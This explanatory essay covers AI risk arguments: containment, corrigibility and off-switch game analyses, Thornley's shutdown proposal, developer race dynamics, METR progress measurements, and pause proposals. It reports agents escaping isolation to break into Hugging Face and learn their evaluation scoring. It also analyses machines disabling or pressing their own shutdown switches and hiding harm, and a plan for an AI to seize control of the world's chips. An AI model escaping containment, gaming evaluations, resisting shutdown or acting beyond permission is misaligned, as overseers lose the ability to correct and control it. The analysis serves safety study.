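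Containment also assumes that developers will try to contain their systems. In 2018, Harris had his doubts but was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that nobody would be stupid enough to release a powerful AI onto the internet. At the 2026 debate, Nate Soares recalled that people used to tell him the same thing. (The museum's transcript attributes this passage to Schmidt too.) Soares said that things often go wrong because people rush to do "the craziest stuff".

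An AI can escape deliberate isolation even if nobody decides to let it out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### A machine that wants to keep its switch

If guards and boxes are unreliable, the alternative is to build a machine that would not try to get past them. An AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off is called *corrigibility*. Yudkowsky thinks a corrigible AI is possible in principle. He told Harris that people could build almost any kind of mind if they knew how, including one that was perfectly intelligent except that it thought 51 was prime.

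In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a way to give a machine its own reason to leave its off switch alone. One of the four researchers was Stuart Russell, whose line about the coffee Yudkowsky had quoted. In their model, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, it has three choices: act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the person its plan and wait, letting them switch it off if they choose.

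Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it's good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot does three times as well by leaving its off switch alone, because a press is evidence that the action was a mistake. The robot would still protect itself against lightning, which could also shut it down but wouldn't be evidence of a mistake.

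Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

Real people make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability the robot assigns to the action being good, and let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 2*q* − 1, and waiting is worth *q* − *e*. A robot that leans towards acting should therefore defer only if *e* is less than 1 − *q*, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. In the example, the advantage of waiting disappears once the person errs 40% of the time.

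| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A robot that is 99% sure should therefore ignore a person who is right 95% of the time. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might reasonably regard all of us as toddlers. The robot is least willing to defer when it is most confident, and if its confidence is misplaced, that is when people most need the switch.

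Designers could try to keep the robot unsure of itself, but in the researchers' calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness drops faster when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that five statistics determine what the robot will do.

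Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out a serious limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by seeing whether they press the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. A real machine would have many such sources, including what people have written about what they want.

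The robot in the off-switch game, though, defers because its designers have already given it the goal of doing what is best for the person. A paperclip maximizer could be very unsure what people want and still have no reason to wait for their permission. The game gives designers a good reason to prefer the robot's kind of goal, but it doesn't explain how to install it, which is the main difficulty in Yudkowsky's argument and the step he expects to go wrong.

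### A machine that doesn't care about its switch

In 2015, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried an approach that doesn't require the machine to care about people. They started with a machine that already had some goal, and looked for an addition to its utility function that would make it accept shutdown without changing its behaviour in other ways. It is hard to decide how much the machine should value shutdown. If it values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to protect itself, but if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to press the shutdown button itself or frighten somebody into pressing it.

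The obvious remedy is to make the two exactly equal. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the result, this can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent machine won't try to stop its switch from working, but it won't try to keep it working either. It would have no reason to fix a loose cable, or to put a switch in a second machine it built to help with its work.

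In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed how general this difficulty is. He proved that agents whose preferences meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to get their shutdown button pressed, or to prevent it from being pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The problem is worse with patient agents, because they care more about the distant future and so will sacrifice more to influence the button.

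Thornley proposes giving up one of those conditions, that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, people might switch off a coffee machine at noon or at five o'clock. The machine could disable the noon switch, but doing so would mean making one less cup of coffee.

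| | Runs until noon | Runs until five |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 cups | 30 cups |
| Tries to disable it | 9 cups | 29 cups |

An ordinary coffee maximizer makes 10 cups if it is shut down at noon and 30 if it runs until five. With an even chance of each, it expects 20 cups if it leaves the switch alone. It expects 29 if it is sure to succeed in tampering, so it disables the switch. Thornley's machine compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time. Tampering would give it 9 cups instead of 10 by noon, or 29 instead of 30 by five, so it leaves the switch alone. It still has a reason to make coffee well, since it prefers 10 cups by noon to 9.

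If a machine has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at five, an extra cup at five doesn't give it one. This differs from the indifference that Soares and Yudkowsky studied, in which the machine values both options equally and one extra cup on either side would make it prefer that option.

Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents this way in small grid-shaped worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button to delay their shutdown. Agents received less reward if they kept choosing the same length of run. They learned to choose between long and short runs more or less at random, and to collect coins efficiently in both.

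An agent on a grid with a few coins is much simpler than a system that understands its own situation, and nobody has shown that this pattern of preferences would survive in such a system. Training can also fail to instil the pattern, as it can with any other goal. The proposal also assumes that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the machine. Thornley argues that it does, but the downside could be very small for a capable system, and a machine that misjudged it might not be deterred.

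Even if the design works, people still have to know when to press the button. A machine that would never give up a cup of coffee to save itself might still do a great deal of harm to get more coffee by noon. It might also hide that harm, because people who noticed could take away its coffee beans.

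## Would competing developers take the time to make it safe?

Designs like Thornley's take time to develop and test, and a developer in a race may not have that time. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky says he doesn't think alignment is impossible, and that a textbook from 60 years in the future might describe a method that isn't very complicated. He worries that people will take too long to find it. He fears that once AI is powerful enough to do good or harm on a very large scale, an aligned version will take two years longer to build than a "sloppy" one, whose makers can see how it behaves but don't understand what happens inside it. The sloppy version would then arrive first, with no aligned version to defend anyone from it.

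Yudkowsky doesn't explain why the delay would be two years, but his argument doesn't depend on that figure. Careful developers have enough time only if their lead over careless ones is longer than the extra time safety takes. Even a two-month delay would be too long for a developer with a one-month lead.

### Two problems, one bigger

Yudkowsky's "big big problem" is that nobody knows how to make a nice AI. His "little big problem" is the arms race. DeepMind might want to build a nice AI, and China might act responsibly, but Russia could then copy China's code and remove the safeguards. He calls this a very large problem too, but sees no point in discussing the race while everyone in it would build something unsafe.

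This ranking affects which remedies could work. Slowing the race would give researchers more time, but they would still have to work out what to build. Helping a well-meaning developer win would achieve nothing if that developer didn't know how to align its AI. Harris says most people think the real danger is a malicious person getting hold of a safe AI, but Yudkowsky rejects this view. A malicious person could do great harm with an AI that follows orders, but keeping AI away from such people would not make an AI that disobeys people any safer.

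### How small cuts add up

Yudkowsky describes a race in which one developer does a little less safety work because this seems to lower the chance of success only slightly. A rival then cuts a bit more to keep up, which can happen even if neither developer is reckless.

Suppose developers A and B are equally likely to build the first AGI. A thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and B's has only a 50% chance. Skipping some tests makes a developer's AI five percentage points less likely to be safe. If only one developer skips them, its chance of finishing first rises to 70%. The table gives A's estimate of the chance that the first AGI will be safe.

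| | B keeps all its tests | B skips some |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps all its tests | 70% | 58.5% |
| A skips some | 74.5% | 65% |

If A alone skips tests, for example, the chance is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.745. Whatever B does, A thinks the world is safer if A skips some tests. If B has an equally low opinion of A, B will reach the same conclusion. Both then skip tests, and the chance is 65% when it could have been 70%. Since the race is even again, both have the same reason to skip more.

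This result depends on mistrust. If A thought B's AI was also 90% likely to be safe, skipping tests alone would lower the chance of a safe outcome from 90% to 86.5%, and A would have no reason to do it except money or glory.

Yudkowsky tells Harris about similar traps, which he calls coordination problems. Scientists would like to leave overpriced journals, but a new journal has no prestige until many of them move to it together. Some started to move after about ten years. Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive before people get much better at solving such problems.

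Some companies have made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

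A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a rival's model already gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, withholding the same instructions protects few people. The argument is much weaker for an AI that its makers can't control, because a second such AI adds another chance of disaster.

### No fire alarm

Developers might stop cutting corners if the danger became obvious to all of them. Yudkowsky doubts this will happen, because "There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence." He describes experiments in which smoke came under the door of a room with three people in it, and someone reacted only about a third of the time. Each person tried to look calm, saw the others looking calm, and concluded there was no emergency. When a fire alarm sounds, people know that everyone else knows about the fire too, so they can leave without embarrassment.

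Yudkowsky doesn't think we can rely on experts' feelings about how far off AGI is. Two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them thought flight was 50 years away. Enrico Fermi said much the same about a nuclear chain reaction two years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these examples because the experts were wrong, and he doesn't count the inventions that really were 50 years away, but the examples do show that not knowing how to build something is a poor reason to assume it is distant.

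In November 2026, METR published an estimate that could have served as an alarm. It found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thought it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded by moving up their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Less than two weeks later, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

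Outsiders could not settle the matter by reading the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. It said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster, so competition had made the warning harder to assess.

### Off switches in every chip

Yudkowsky's remedy in 2018 didn't depend on everyone agreeing. He thought the makers of the first AGI should give it the single narrow task of installing off switches in all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. The chips would shut down if anyone seemed to be building an overly intelligent system.

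Harris had hoped that good AI would protect people from bad AI, much as security software protects them from malicious code. Yudkowsky replied that defending against something smarter than you is a completely different problem. He argued that an AI simple enough for its makers to understand and trust would be too weak to fight an unrestrained superintelligence, so it would have to stop anyone from building one.

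Although the task's goal is narrow, the AI would have to reach chips belonging to every company and army, presumably without their permission, and governments could easily treat that as an attack. Its makers would first have to solve the big big problem, which Yudkowsky says would take a miracle. The AI would also have to become much more powerful than everyone else's before any rival caught up.

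That last condition depends on *rapid capability gain*, the claim that AGI, once it exists, would become far more powerful within about a year. Yudkowsky considers this probable but not certain. He says his scenario does not happen if the growth takes 20 years.

### AlphaZero and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaZero. A talented person who had never seen a game of Go would play badly after a day alone with a board. People learned to play well over centuries, as masters taught students. AlphaZero surpassed them in less than a day without studying any human games. Yudkowsky thinks this refutes the idea that one mind can't beat a whole civilization. He also argues that as human brains evolved to be larger, extra size brought increasing benefits, so intelligence does not necessarily become harder to gain as it increases.

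He had made a similar argument about an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long debated whether AI would "foom", with one system suddenly outgrowing the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted the program's simple design as evidence against Hanson's view.

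Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small project could outpace everyone else combined across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of the many simple, general tools in computer science that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. In his experience, people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He therefore argued that finding one more tool would not let its inventors take over the world.

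Yudkowsky told Harris that he had asked Hanson what would change his mind, short of the world ending, and could not remember a reply. Hanson had already described evidence that might change his mind when he asked believers in foom to collect data on software projects and show that AI projects have unusually broad uses and unusually large, sudden gains. Hanson doesn't put the chance of foom at zero, but thinks it has had too much attention.

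Language models have strengthened Yudkowsky's case about design. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* credits him with correctly judging that Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, was unpromising. Developers instead got broad abilities by training one general kind of network on huge amounts of text. But Hanson's doubt about a single winner has held up well so far. When Hong (2026) tested leading models for the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, one of the top two models on Epoch's capability index came from Anthropic and the other from OpenAI.

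### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*. An AI with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report much faster growth. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months and adds that recent models can complete tasks that would take a person roughly a working week. At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

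The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

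METR's longest horizons also come from tasks with checkable answers. AI did worse when METR asked it to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. None of the six models that Hong tried on Epoch's real work met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

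Time horizons show AI improving very quickly before AGI, but they can't show what would happen in the year after it. AI's contribution to AI research is more relevant to that, because better AI could speed up the research that improves it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting if AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Some of that progress comes from more computing power rather than better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times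 the labour.

On these figures, ten times the research labour only doubles the overall pace, which is a reason to doubt a sudden leap. But better AI would speed up research again, and Cotra points out that simply extrapolating this acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations are very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

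Fast progress at several companies at once would complicate Yudkowsky's 2018 plan. It would leave little time for safety work, and the first AGI might have rivals nearly as powerful, whose chips it could not simply switch off.

### From a machine to a treaty

Yudkowsky later gave up on having an AI stop the race and asked governments to do it. In March 2023, after an open letter had called for a six-month pause, he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME, demanding an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to track every GPU sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

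His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same demand in more detail. An international authority would monitor powerful chips, and nobody could keep more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 outside its supervision. Countries would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI. The plan still relies on controlling chips, as in 2018, but it doesn't require anyone to align an AGI first.

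In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at EleutherAI, argued against pausing AI development. She argued that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on the most advanced models, so a pause would slow their work too. Some development would move to countries with looser rules, or underground. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly once it ended.

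Yudkowsky and Soares's restrictions on chips and research would reduce that leap, but they require far more intrusive policing. Belrose's point about learning from advanced models holds only if the lessons still apply to much smarter ones, which Yudkowsky doubts. Her worry about countries that refuse to join is harder to answer, because a halt that binds only careful developers would let careless ones take the lead.

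Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026).

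Outside testing could reduce the mistrust that makes each developer want to cut corners on safety, if rivals believed the results. But the United States, China and Google did not sign the Paris Call, so OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing against a company that had made no such promise.
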